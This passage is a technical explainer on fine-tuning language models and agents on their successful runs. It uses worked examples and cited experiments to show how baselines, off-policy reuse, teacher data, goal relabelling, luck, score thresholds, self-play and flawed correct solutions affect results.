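A *baseline* $b$ is a number that the algorithm subtracts from every reward, so that a success counts as $1-b$ and a failure as $-b$. This subtracts $b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)]$ from the expected gradient. That term is zero because the probabilities of all possible runs always add up to one. The baseline therefore changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not the expected gradient.

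The two actions above show how much noise a baseline can remove. Suppose the model's only parameter is the log-odds of the worse action. Without a baseline, a success with the worse action raises the parameter by 0.5, a success with the better action lowers it by 0.5, and a failure leaves it unchanged. The average change is $0.15\times0.5-0.30\times0.5=-0.075$ per attempt. With a baseline of 0.45, the agent's success rate, the average is still −0.075, but the variance falls from 0.107 to 0.056, so the developer needs about half as many attempts for the same precision. A success with the worse action still makes that action more likely, but it raises the parameter by 0.275 instead of 0.5.

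Training on fresh successes alone can come close to algorithms that also use failures. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, sampling from the latest model in every round. The untrained model averaged 23.6% over three benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for the best successes-only version and 56.3% for GRPO, which uses each task's average reward as a baseline. Successes-only training was faster at first, but the variety of the model's answers shrank more quickly, and its progress slowed after about 100 rounds. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to reduced exploration. Sampling error may contribute: if one approach happens to do well among four attempts, the model uses it more often in the next round, leaving fewer attempts that could show another approach is better.

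A badly chosen baseline can also add noise. Xiong and colleagues tested REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, which, apart from scale, is the same as using a fixed baseline of one half. On a smaller Llama model it scored 24.2%, compared with 27.6% for the best successes-only version. The largest improvement came from dropping problems on which every answer was wrong. The updates from such problems average out to zero over many samples, but with only four samples they make whatever answers the model happened to write less likely.

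### Many training steps on the same runs

Training on successful runs matches REINFORCE only for the first step. After that, the model has changed, and the stored runs no longer show how it would behave. Russo points out that further steps move the model towards copying the old policy's successes instead of following the current policy's gradient. With few runs, the model also learns chance patterns in them. If a task's only success used the worse action, every further pass over the data pushes the model towards that action, whereas new attempts would soon include successes with the better one.

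A baseline can also cause harm on old data, because the term it subtracts averages to zero only while the model matches the policy that produced the runs. Le Roux and colleagues proved that once the two differ, a positive baseline pushes the model away from that policy and a negative one pulls the model towards it. Failed runs are a particular problem because the training objective can improve without limit as the probability of a failed run approaches zero. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on stored runs with plain REINFORCE, it improved at first and then produced mostly unusable answers. Training on successes alone remained stable but was less accurate than their own method, which gives a failed run less weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it.

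Several methods try to correct for the model's drift by *importance weighting*. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the runs, the current model's success rate is

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right]$$

The ratio gives more weight to runs that the current model is more likely to produce than the old one was. Ordinary cloning has no such weight. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following work by Qin and Springenberg, shows what cloning optimises instead. Every positive number $u$ satisfies $u\ge1+\log u$, and putting the ratio in place of $u$ gives

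$$\rho(\theta)\ \ge\ \text{constant}+\rho(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid R=1\big]$$

The last term is the cloning objective, so cloning raises a lower bound on the success rate. The bound is exact at the start and becomes looser as the model moves away from $\mu$. According to *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), Qin and Springenberg address this by adding importance weights based on the policy that generated the data. *GFT* (2026) analyses the mismatch between the model and the data by rewriting the fine-tuning gradient as an average over the model's own outputs. In that form, each recorded output has a weight of one divided by its current probability, so an output the model would produce 1% of the time gets a weight of 100.

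Cloning lowers the probability of the worse of the two actions only to 33%, its share of the successful runs, while the importance-weighted objective keeps improving until the model always takes the better action. But the weights correct for changes in the model, not for luck in the sample. With four attempts per task, the worse action has more successes than the better one in 22% of the tasks with any success. On those tasks, the weighted objective is highest when the model always takes the worse action, so weighting can increase the damage from sampling error.

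The weights also vary widely, because a run's ratio is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Developers therefore often use a separate ratio for each token and *clip* it, which limits how much one token can influence the update. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, unclipped weights did worse than no weights, while clipped weights raised the Qwen average from 52.3% to 56.1%.

In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) apply clipping to imitation. They observe that ordinary fine-tuning is a policy gradient that gives every recorded action an advantage of 1. In their version, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability is more than 28% above its level in a recent copy of the model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for many passes over a set of long maths solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its maths average from 20.1% to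 36.8% but cut its score on a test of following instructions from 78.1% to 33.5%. With clipping, the scores were 35.9% and 69.8%. Clipping limits how far any habit can spread, without distinguishing good habits from bad ones.

Reusing old runs may hurt accuracy more than ignoring failures does. Xiong and colleagues found a near-tie between GRPO and successes-only training when both used fresh samples, but *Is it RL or Data?* found that GRPO won by 8 to 11 percentage points when the successes came from a single draw from the original model. Training made four or eight passes over those successes and barely changed the model's accuracy. However, this experiment used at most 100 training problems, compared with about 860,000 in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, and GRPO also had a higher learning rate. A three-round version of successes-only training closed only about 30% of the gap, and the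 experiment did not include a version that took fresh samples at every step.

### Runs from a teacher

When the runs come from another model, a poor action can become more likely even if the developer has unlimited data and a perfect fit. Suppose a teacher takes a poor action 20% of the time and succeeds in 40% of those runs, compared with 80% when it takes the better action. Its overall success rate is 72%. The filter reduces the poor action's share to

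$$\frac{0.2\times0.4}{0.72}\approx 11\%$$

A student that copies these runs takes the poor action 11% of the time. If it previously did so 2% of the time, and would do as well as the teacher after either action, its success rate at this decision falls from 79.2% to 75.6%. Filtering does improve on the teacher's 72%, as the theorem guarantees, but not by enough to match the student's original rate. The developer would need four rounds of filtering and resampling from the teacher to bring the poor action below the student's original 2%.

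The student's overall success rate may still rise if the teacher is better at most other decisions, which is usually why a developer chose that teacher. A developer who checks only that rate can therefore miss poor actions the student has learned from the teacher.

A teacher's skill can also weaken the filter. Suppose the teacher makes a mistake in 20% of its runs, and succeeds 80% of the time after making it and 90% of the time otherwise. Keeping only the successful runs lowers the mistake's share from 20% to about 18%. If the student recovers less well, the same mistake lowers its chance of success much more. Lan and colleagues observed such a difference in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one run, GPT-3.5 was looking for a wall lamp, clicked on a table lamp by mistake and went back to search again. The smaller model they were training could complete this task from the beginning, but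 it failed when they started it from the mistaken click. The student could learn to recover by copying the teacher's successful recoveries, but until it recovers as reliably as the teacher, the success labels understate how harmful the mistake is.

Training on a stronger model's answers can lower a student model's overall score. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 filtered problems with solutions written by a 235-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 56.4% to 52.2%. The experiment does not show that poor actions caused the drop. The cause could instead be that the training problems were all multiple-choice, or that the student copied a style of reasoning it could not carry through.

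### Easy tasks supply most of the successes

If a developer keeps every successful run, a task the agent solves 90% of the time contributes nine times as many runs as one it solves 10% of the time. In one training set from *Is it RL or Data?*, 34 of the 100 problems were hard for the original model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 successful samples. Five problems supplied none. On hard test problems, the original model scored 29.0%, the models trained on successes scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and those trained with GRPO scored between 40.7% and 58.0%.

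An imbalance like this can spread habits that suit only easy tasks. Suppose half of an agent's shopping tasks have a suitable product on the first page of results, and the agent buys it 80% of the time. In the other half, the agent has to click "Next" to find one. It does so 30% of the time and succeeds in 40% of those cases; otherwise it buys something unsuitable. Out of 100 tasks, the filter keeps 40 easy successes and 6 hard ones. A model that can tell when a page has no suitable product will learn to click "Next" on every such page, because all 6 hard successes did. But a model that learns only how often successful runs click "Next" will click it 13% of the time (6 of 46), even on the hard tasks, where the original agent clicked it 30% of the time.

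Lan and colleagues found a similar problem in WebShop. GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those successes and then on its own successes over several rounds. It learned to solve some of the tasks GPT-4 had failed, but about half remained unsolved. In many of its failures, the model bought an unsuitable product instead of clicking "Next" or going back. GPT-4 had tried "Next" on 16.8% of tasks but often failed later for another reason, so the filter discarded the useful click with the rest of the run. This is evidence that training failed to spread a good action, which is weaker than evidence that it made a poor one more common.

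The Exploring Expert Failures method recovers some of those clicks. The model being trained takes over from GPT-4 at several points in each run, in a separate attempt each time. If it succeeds from a point partway through a failed run, GPT-4's earlier actions probably helped, and the developer can train on them. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the actions in between probably did harm. Training then leaves those actions out and, where possible, includes a successful recovery from them. This raised the success rate on test tasks to 58.4%, compared with 53.6% for rejection sampling fine-tuning with the same number of attempts per task. Adding failed runs by the weaker GPT-3.5 raised it to 62.0%. The method only works if the environment can restart from any recorded point, which is possible in a simulated shop but not on most live websites.

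A simpler remedy is to limit how much each easy task contributes. Lan and colleagues kept at most one full solution per task. Le Roux and colleagues kept one correct answer per maths problem and filled the rest of the training set with wrong answers, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4% to 79.6%. Wen and colleagues multiplied the loss on each recorded solution by one minus the model's current success rate on that problem, estimated from two attempts. A successful run would have the same weight if the success rate were its baseline, so problems that the model already solves every time have no effect. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% on MATH-500, slightly above its original 56.4%, so the weighting mainly prevented the damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

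In *Is it RL or Data?*, removing problems that were always or never solved did not help. The remaining problems still contributed samples in proportion to how easy they were. Limiting the samples per problem might have worked better, but the experiment did not test this.

### Runs relabelled for other goals

When successes are scarce, a developer can relabel failures as successes at other goals, as with the robot that set out for the door and ended up at the window. Eysenbach and colleagues found that this method can do harm. The harm comes from averaging the agent's behaviour over different requests, and a short calculation shows how large the harm can be.

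Suppose action A leads to the door 75% of the time and to the window 25% of the time, and action B does the reverse. The agent chooses A 95% of the time when asked for the door, and B 95% of the time when asked for the window. If users request each goal equally often, half of all runs use A. Of all the runs that end at the door, 75% used A, so an agent that copies them chooses A only 75% of the time when asked for the door. Its success rate falls from 72.5% to 62.5%, and a second round of copying does not change it.

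This causes the 13% loss in Eysenbach and colleagues' example. They also proved that repeated rounds can make an agent steadily worse in some environments. More data or a larger network would not help, because the loss comes from the developer's choice of which runs to combine. Averaging can be useful when different goals call for similar actions, because it reduces sampling error in that case.

The request normally keeps a language agent's runs for different goals apart, but relabelling replaces it with a goal that the run achieved. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested relabelling in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model read the runs of a 1-billion-parameter agent and listed every goal that each run had achieved. In one run, the agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It went to the microwave, and later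 took a mug from the coffee machine and put it on the fridge. The run became a demonstration of putting a mug on a fridge, even though the trip to the microwave did not help achieve that goal.

To avoid teaching such detours, the larger model also marked which actions were relevant to the new goal. Li and colleagues then used *loss masking*, which keeps irrelevant actions in the text the agent reads but does not train the agent to produce them. With 800 ordinary demonstrations, the agent succeeded in 62.9% of tasks in familiar rooms. Adding relabelled runs with masking raised this to 85.0%, but adding them without masking left it unchanged. With more than 3,200 demonstrations, the success rates were 82.1% without relabelled runs, 93.6% with masked ones and 87.1% with unmasked ones. Li and colleagues suggest that masking matters most for weak agents because they wander back and forth more.

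Relabelled runs also tend to have easy goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve those by accident. Simple requests to put an object somewhere dominated the new data. Requests to examine an object made up less than 5% of it, and the agent trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded on about 55% of these requests. Li and colleagues partly corrected the imbalance by sampling runs more often if they had many relevant actions and few irrelevant ones. With the full set of demonstrations, this raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 93.3% to 97.8%.

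The new labels can also be wrong. In a manual check of 200 relabelled runs, 20 had incorrect labels. In one of these, the agent used the fridge to cool a tomato, but the larger model labelled the run as putting a cool tomato in the fridge. Training on that run teaches the agent to stop before it has put the tomato away.

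## Luck, weak opponents and score thresholds

A common objection to copying successful runs is that it rewards luck. The ml-notes proof answers this objection for exact copying with yes-or-no success. But the objection holds when "success" means a score above some threshold, and partly holds in games, where the odds of winning depend on the opponent.

### Splitting a result into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, describe two people who each buy a lottery ticket with their favourite numbers. One of them wins a million dollars. Both choices were equally good, so the whole difference came from the draw. To separate the two influences in general, Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment's random responses as the moves of an imaginary second player, "nature", and calculate advantages for those moves too. For a run with a single yes-or-no result at the end, their formula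 becomes

$$R = V(s_1)+\underbrace{\sum_t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\big(V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

where the value after the last action is the result itself. The skill part is the sum of the agent's advantages. Each term in the luck part is the change in the chance of success when the environment responds. In the booking example the website responded predictably, so every luck term was zero.

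The three file servers, which deliver 20%, 60% and 90% of the time, do involve luck. An agent that chooses equally among them succeeds 56.7% of the time, and its successful runs split as follows:

| Server | Share of successful runs | Starting chance | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.8% | 0.567 | −0.367 | +0.800 |
| B | 35.3% | 0.567 | +0.033 | +0.400 |
| C | 52.9% | 0.567 | +0.333 | +0.100 |
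| Average | | 0.567 | +0.145 | +0.288 |

The starting chance, skill and luck in each row add up to 1. The average skill, 0.145, is exactly the agent's gain from one round of exact copying. The average luck, 0.288, does not carry over, because a model can copy the choice of server but not the server's response, and luck averages out to zero over many new runs. Luck therefore makes the training data look better than the trained agent will be, but it does not make the agent worse than it was before training.

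### Lucky events change what the data covers

Suppose an agent opens a website that shows an error page half the time. The agent completes the task in 90% of the runs without the error page and 10% of the runs with it. Out of 100 runs, 50 succeed, and only 5 of those include the error page. An agent trained on those 50 runs will still see the error page half the time, because it doesn't control the website, but only 10% of its training runs include the page.

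Exact copying still does no harm here, since it treats each situation separately and the five successes show what worked on the error page. An imperfect fit is more of a problem, because Russo's bound on the error grows with the square root of $M$. $M$ is the largest ratio between how often the copied policy visits a situation and how often the successful runs did. His paper prints this ratio inverted, but the bound does not hold in that form. In this example $M$ is 0.5/0.1, or 5, so the bound is about 2.2 times as large as it would be without luck.

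Plain text generation involves no randomness from outside the model, so $M$ stays at 1, but $M$ can differ from 1 when an agent deals with live websites, simulated users or opponents.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proved a related limit for Decision Transformers and similar methods. These methods train on all runs to predict an action from the situation and the eventual outcome, and are then given a good outcome as the target. Even with unlimited data, such an agent reliably reaches its target only if the environment responds the same way in the runs that reached that target as it does across all runs. The website above does not meet this condition, since it shows the error page in 50% of all runs but 10% of successful ones. Copying successes still provably cannot lower the success rate, but luck can stop copying from making success certain.

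Paster and colleagues observed this shortfall in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which the agent gets 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The training data mixed games by a random player with games by a trained expert. A Decision Transformer with a target of 1 won 57% of its games at best, while CQL, an algorithm that estimates action values, won 70%. The transformer did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them, so sampling error does not explain the gap.

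A random player's lucky wins probably reinforce poor actions. Suppose half the games come from a player who wins 30% of the time and half from one who wins 80%. The weaker player then supplies 27% of the wins. An agent that imitates the two players in those proportions wins 66% of its games, which is better than their average of 55% but worse than the stronger player's 80%.

Paster and colleagues developed a method called ESPER to remove this kind of luck. It sorts runs into groups so that knowing a run's group does not help predict how the environment responded. It then replaces each run's reward with the average for its group, so a lucky win counts no more than an unlucky loss from the same behaviour. ESPER won 81% of the 2048 games. It needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, which may be hard to learn for something like the open web.

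### When success means a high score

Many tasks end in a score instead of a yes or no, and developers often keep the runs that score above a threshold. ml-notes shows how this can go wrong with two actions. One always scores 0.1, and the other is a gamble that scores +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages 0. An agent that chooses equally between them averages 0.05. If the developer keeps only runs that score above 0.1, every remaining run is a winning gamble. A model trained on these runs gambles every time, and its average falls to 0.

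More data would not help because the filter treats scores of 0.1 and −1 as the same kind of failure. The training data therefore doesn't show how much the gamble can lose.

A low threshold can cause the opposite problem by making the agent too cautious. In a second example from ml-notes, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 100 in a tenth of the runs and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10. An agent that chooses each action half the time averages 5.5. Keeping every run with a reward above zero leaves ten runs of the first action for each run of the second, and an agent trained on those runs averages about 1.8.

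Rewarding speed causes a milder version of this problem. If a success after $t$ steps is worth $0.99^t$, a 50-step route that always succeeds is worth 0.605, and a one-step route that succeeds 70% of the time is worth 0.693. Copying all successes makes the agent favour the slow route. If it initially chose each route equally often, its average value falls from 0.649 to 0.641. ml-notes proved that when the longest run has $T$ steps, the agent keeps at least a fraction $0.99^T$ of its original value. That is 61% for 50 steps but less than 1% for 500, so the guarantee is weak for long runs.

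Whether copying high scorers counts as a failure depends on the comparison. In a gambling task from Paster and colleagues, one action always pays 1. A second also pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a third averages −5. The runs come from a policy that picks each action a third of the time and averages about −2.2. Of the runs that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third the second action, so a model that copies them averages

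$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

This is much better than the policy that produced the runs, but far below the 1 that the agent could have scored every time. In the experiment, the Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, while CQL and ESPER both reached 1.0.

### Russo's formula for thresholds

Russo describes how to restore the guarantee. The developer rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled score. A run that scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of entering the training data. The average label then equals the average rescaled score, so improving one improves the other. In the first ml-notes example, the safe action's rescaled score is 0.55 and the gamble's average is 0.5. Copying raises the safe action's share from 50% to 52.4%, and the average score on the original scale from 0.05 to 0.052.

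This gain is tiny, and a threshold can do much better because it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. Russo's formula compares the two methods for a single decision:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the threshold}}{\text{gain with faithful labels}}=\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}(s)}{\mathcal I(s)}}}_{\text{discrimination}}\times\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}\big(A,\tilde A\big)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

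Both gains are in the true average score. As before, $\mathcal I$ is action-influence and $A$ is the advantage. A tilde marks the same quantities calculated with success defined as passing the threshold. Discrimination is high when actions differ widely in how often they pass the threshold. Alignment is the correlation between an action's true advantage and its advantage at passing the threshold, which ranges from −1 to 1.

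In the ml-notes gamble, the safe action never passes the threshold and the gamble passes half the time. Discrimination is 21, but alignment is −1 because only the worse action passes. The harm from the threshold is therefore 21 times the benefit from faithful labels.

Russo's example has 100 slot-machine arms that pay between 0 and 1. One arm reliably pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but mostly pay either very high or very low amounts. The agent starts by choosing all arms equally often. The table shows the result of one round of exact copying, assuming for simplicity that the 99 arms all have the same spread, in the middle of Russo's range.

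| Runs kept | Best arm passes | Ordinary arm passes | Best arm's share after copying | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before copying) | | | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Score above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Score above 0.9 | 58% | 20% | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| Score above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 improves the average by more than twice as much as faithful labels do. But the highest scores come from volatile arms, so above about 0.97 an ordinary arm is more likely to pass than the best one, and copying starts to do harm.

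Developers who keep a fixed top percentage of their runs are also using a score threshold, though they may not know its value. In this example, keeping the top 10% sets the threshold at about 0.976, just past the point where copying becomes harmful.

### A move that only beats weak opponents

In a game, the opponent is part of the environment. Suppose an agent chooses between a trap and a solid move. The trap wins 70% of games against weak opponents, who fall for it, but only 20% against strong ones. The solid move wins 60% against weak opponents and 50% against strong ones. The agent initially plays both equally often, and the developer collects its games against weak opponents and trains it to imitate the ones it won.

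| Rounds of copying | Trap's share | Wins against weak opponents | Wins against strong opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 54% | 65.4% | 33.8% |
| 10 | 82% | 68.2% | 25.3% |
| 20 | 96% | 69.6% | 21.3% |

With further rounds, the win rate against strong opponents approaches 20%. This is consistent with the improvement proof, because the agent gets better in every round at beating the opponents it trained against. A developer who tests only against those opponents sees steady progress.

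If the developer had collected games against strong opponents, one round of copying would have cut the trap's share to 29%. With a mixture of weak and strong opponents, copying raises the trap's share only if more than three quarters of the games are against weak ones. If the agent can recognise which kind of opponent it faces, it can learn a separate choice for each.

*Self-play*, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, keeps the opponent at the agent's own level. But the opponent changes every round, and the proof compares the new policy with the old one only against the old opponent. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, and the developer discards draws and copies the winning side. The agent starts by winning 28% of games against itself, and after one round of copying it wins 37% against its old version. After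 two rounds, it plays paper 60% of the time. After four rounds it favours scissors, and after six it is back to its original strategy of 60% rock, even though it improved against its previous opponent in every round.

### Language models trained on the winning side

Several experiments have tested this kind of training on language models. In *Reasoning, Memorization, and Fine-Tuning Language Models for Non-Cooperative Games*, Yang, Berthellemy and Topcu (2024) used an unreleased variant of the board game Stratego, in which players can't see the rank of every enemy piece. They built a system that split the work of choosing a move among four copies of GPT-4o-mini, and had it play 100 games against itself on a small board. For each of two subtasks, they fine-tuned a model on 1,060 outputs from the winning side. On a larger board, the system's win rate against simpler ways of using the same model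 rose by about 10% on average. The original system's win rate had a standard deviation of 14 to 23 percentage points across sets of 40 games, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model play itself at six games, then fine-tuned it on every action from the winning side. They also trained a version with a step-level method, which judges each move by how often the player who made it in that position went on to win. Each model then played 100 games against each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a random player and a search program. The table gives the average win rates, with a draw counted as half a win.

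| Game | Original model | Copying winners | Step-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 33.6% | 37.5% | 50.3% |
| Connect Four | 38.6% | 27.2% | 52.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 42.4% | 60.5% | 53.1% |
| Kuhn poker | 24.9% | 49.0% | 42.5% |
| Liar's dice | 21.6% | 55.4% | 58.8% |
| Nim | 32.0% | 31.4% | 43.3% |
| Average | 32.2% | 43.5% | 50.1% |

Copying winners helped in four games, made little difference in Nim and made play worse in Connect Four. It even beat the step-level method in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker.

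The Connect Four results resemble the trap example. After copying winning runs, the model won slightly more often against the random player (66% instead of 62%) but much less often against GPT-4 (33% instead of 46%) and GPT-3.5 (10% instead of 46%). Across all six games, the trained model beat the original in 73% of direct matches, so it had improved against the opponent it trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the decline came from poor moves in the winning runs, but they did not measure which moves became more common, so the cause could also be overfitting or a few bad habits learned by chance.

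Zhang and colleagues also varied the training opponent, though only with the step-level method. Self-play worked best. Games against very weak or very strong opponents produced a narrower range of moves, because the better player kept winning in the same ways. The results got worse when they repeated examples from games against a search program to match the number from self-play.

Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three games. When it trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its gains on other games and on reasoning tests levelled off, and self-play did better. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit a fixed opponent. The smaller gains elsewhere are better evidence for this than the rising win rate,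 which any successful training would produce.

Liu and colleagues also dealt with another form of luck, the advantage one side may have from the start. In tic-tac-toe the first player wins more often, so a filter that keeps winners collects more examples of playing first than of playing second. They subtracted a separate baseline for each role, so that a win from the favoured side counted for less. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

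In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) found a harmful habit that spread through copying. Two copies of GPT-3.5 negotiated over a set of books, hats and balls, and then each privately submitted its proposed share. Neither scored unless the two proposals added up to the full set. Liao and colleagues ran 500 games per round, fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores, and repeated this for up to ten rounds.

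This worked well when the players' interests overlapped. When each player scored only its own items, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 points in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against humans. Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often. In games with humans that ended in a deal, scores did not rise over the rounds.

When one player's gain was the other's loss, the filter kept few games, even though Liao and colleagues relaxed it to include valid deals that scored zero. The model learned to submit the items that the other player should receive. Suppose two players agree to split three books two to one. If both submit the other's share, the proposals still total three and the deal is valid. If only one does, they total two or four and the deal fails. The habit therefore worked in self-play but rarely with other partners. In preliminary tests with humans,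 the model failed to reach a deal in about 95% of games, and its results against GPT-4 did not improve.

Liao and colleagues attribute this to the small number of successes, some of which happened to use inverted proposals. Self-play then made the habit permanent, because as it became more common, each copy was more likely to meet a partner that shared it, and the habit's measured success rate rose. Better estimates of each action's value would not have prevented this, because inverted proposals really were good actions in self-play.

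Team games add another problem because players share a result. In Werewolf, a hidden team of werewolves tries to avoid being identified by the villagers. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on this game, giving every output a reward of 1 if its side wins and 0 if it loses. A villager who accuses the wrong person gets the full reward if the other villagers win anyway. The paper still reports that training helped, with the werewolves' win rate rising from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained model.

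The update formula implies that one round of exact copying would make a careless accusation only a tenth less likely if that accusation lowers the team's chance of winning from 50% to 45%.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) bases its training rewards on how accurately a player works out the others' roles and how well it influences them, rather than on the shared result of winning or losing. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. The two experiments used different set-ups, so their gains are not directly comparable, but the second shows that a model can learn to win without being rewarded for winning.

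## Correct answers that contain wrong steps

The mistakes that a success filter misses are easier to see in maths problems than in games. A program can compare the final answer with a known one, but the steps usually go unchecked, and no opponent or random event affects the result. Researchers can therefore count how many of the accepted solutions contain mistakes.

A *flawed positive* is a run that passes the success check although at least one of its steps is wrong. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Betty wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? A language model correctly added up the gifts to get 45, then wrote that Betty needs 200 dollars in total.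 It never used that figure, and went on to halve 100, subtract 45 and give the right answer, 5.

Other flawed positives depend on coincidence. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about choosing four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. The model split the choices into three cases, but its descriptions of the second and third only repeated the first. It counted three options in each case and got nine, which is correct. In other solutions, the model skips some of the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flawed positives of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into six types, including "miracle steps", where a crucial result appears without any derivation that the annotators could follow.

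If a model copies the correct answers exactly, the share of them that contain wrong steps stays the same, just as the share of rambling answers did.

### More solutions to the same problems

Setlur and colleagues first had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write and solve new problems similar to those in GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They then fine-tuned two weaker 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, on different amounts of this data. The error rate fell slowly as the number of examples $D$ grew, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

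Next, Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model and kept up to four correct ones, chosen to differ from each other. They trained a fresh copy of the original DeepSeek model on these. It did better than the model trained on GPT-4 and Gemini solutions at every size, and about as well as doubling the number of problems would have achieved. Even with only one solution per problem, training on the self-generated ones gave a result more than a percentage point better. They attribute this to the solutions being easier to fit, because the original model already gave them a higher probability and so fitting them required less memorisation.

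When the researchers held the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, the error rate levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually rose. They attribute this to wrong and irrelevant steps that the answer check had missed.

This result is consistent with the improvement theorem, which compares the trained model with the model that wrote the solutions, whereas the rise in errors was relative to models trained on fewer solutions. The experiment also does not rule out other explanations. A model that sees six solutions to each problem instead of one may overfit those problems, and the extra solutions may come mostly from easy problems.

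### Wrong steps inserted on purpose

To test their explanation, Setlur and colleagues put more wrong steps into the training data. They had the model continue several times from each step of failed solutions to find the steps that most often led to a wrong answer. They then inserted these steps at random points in correct solutions and left the rest unchanged, so every solution still ended with the right answer.

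One of the resulting solutions is to a problem about Carl, who takes 12 marbles out of a jar, loses half of them, takes out 10 more and receives 25 from his mother. The solution correctly reaches 16, then wrongly adds 12 to get 28 marbles "left". The next step doesn't use the 28; it adds 25 to 16 and gets the right answer, 41.

A model trained on such solutions did worse than the model that had written the original ones. Setlur and colleagues found that it often produced more wrong steps of this kind.

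They attribute the damage to *causal confusion*, a known problem in imitation learning in which a model learns to rely on something that accompanies a good action but isn't a reason to take it. For example, a model trained on recordings of driving might learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, because the light is on in most recordings of braking. In the marble solution, the loss trains the model to predict the correct addition from everything before it, including the 28. The model may therefore learn that a pointless sum normally comes before the next step. The correct step always follows in training, but on a new problem the model may continue from the wrong number.

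The experiment shows that wrong steps in the training data do harm and that models copy them. It does not show that a success filter makes such steps more common, because the researchers inserted them after filtering. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in 10% of those attempts but 60% of the others. Only 4% of its successful solutions would then contain the mistake. Inserting the mistake into all of them removes the evidence that it usually leads to failure.

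A developer can accidentally remove this evidence by showing a model the answer and asking it to write a solution. Every solution then ends correctly, however poor the reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such solutions with those from an otherwise identical pipeline that hid the answer. Training on the first kind lowered the MATH-500 score by 16.2 percentage points. Most of the harm came from solutions that stated the answer early instead of deriving it, which doesn't help a student model that has to find the answer itself. Instructing the model that wrote the solutions to derive the result first recovered about two thirds of the loss. When that model could not see the answer, the student scored 95.1%, almost the same as the 95.2% it scored before training. This is stronger evidence about cloning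 than the inserted steps, since a developer might really use the procedure that produced the flawed solutions.

### Flawed positives during reinforcement learning

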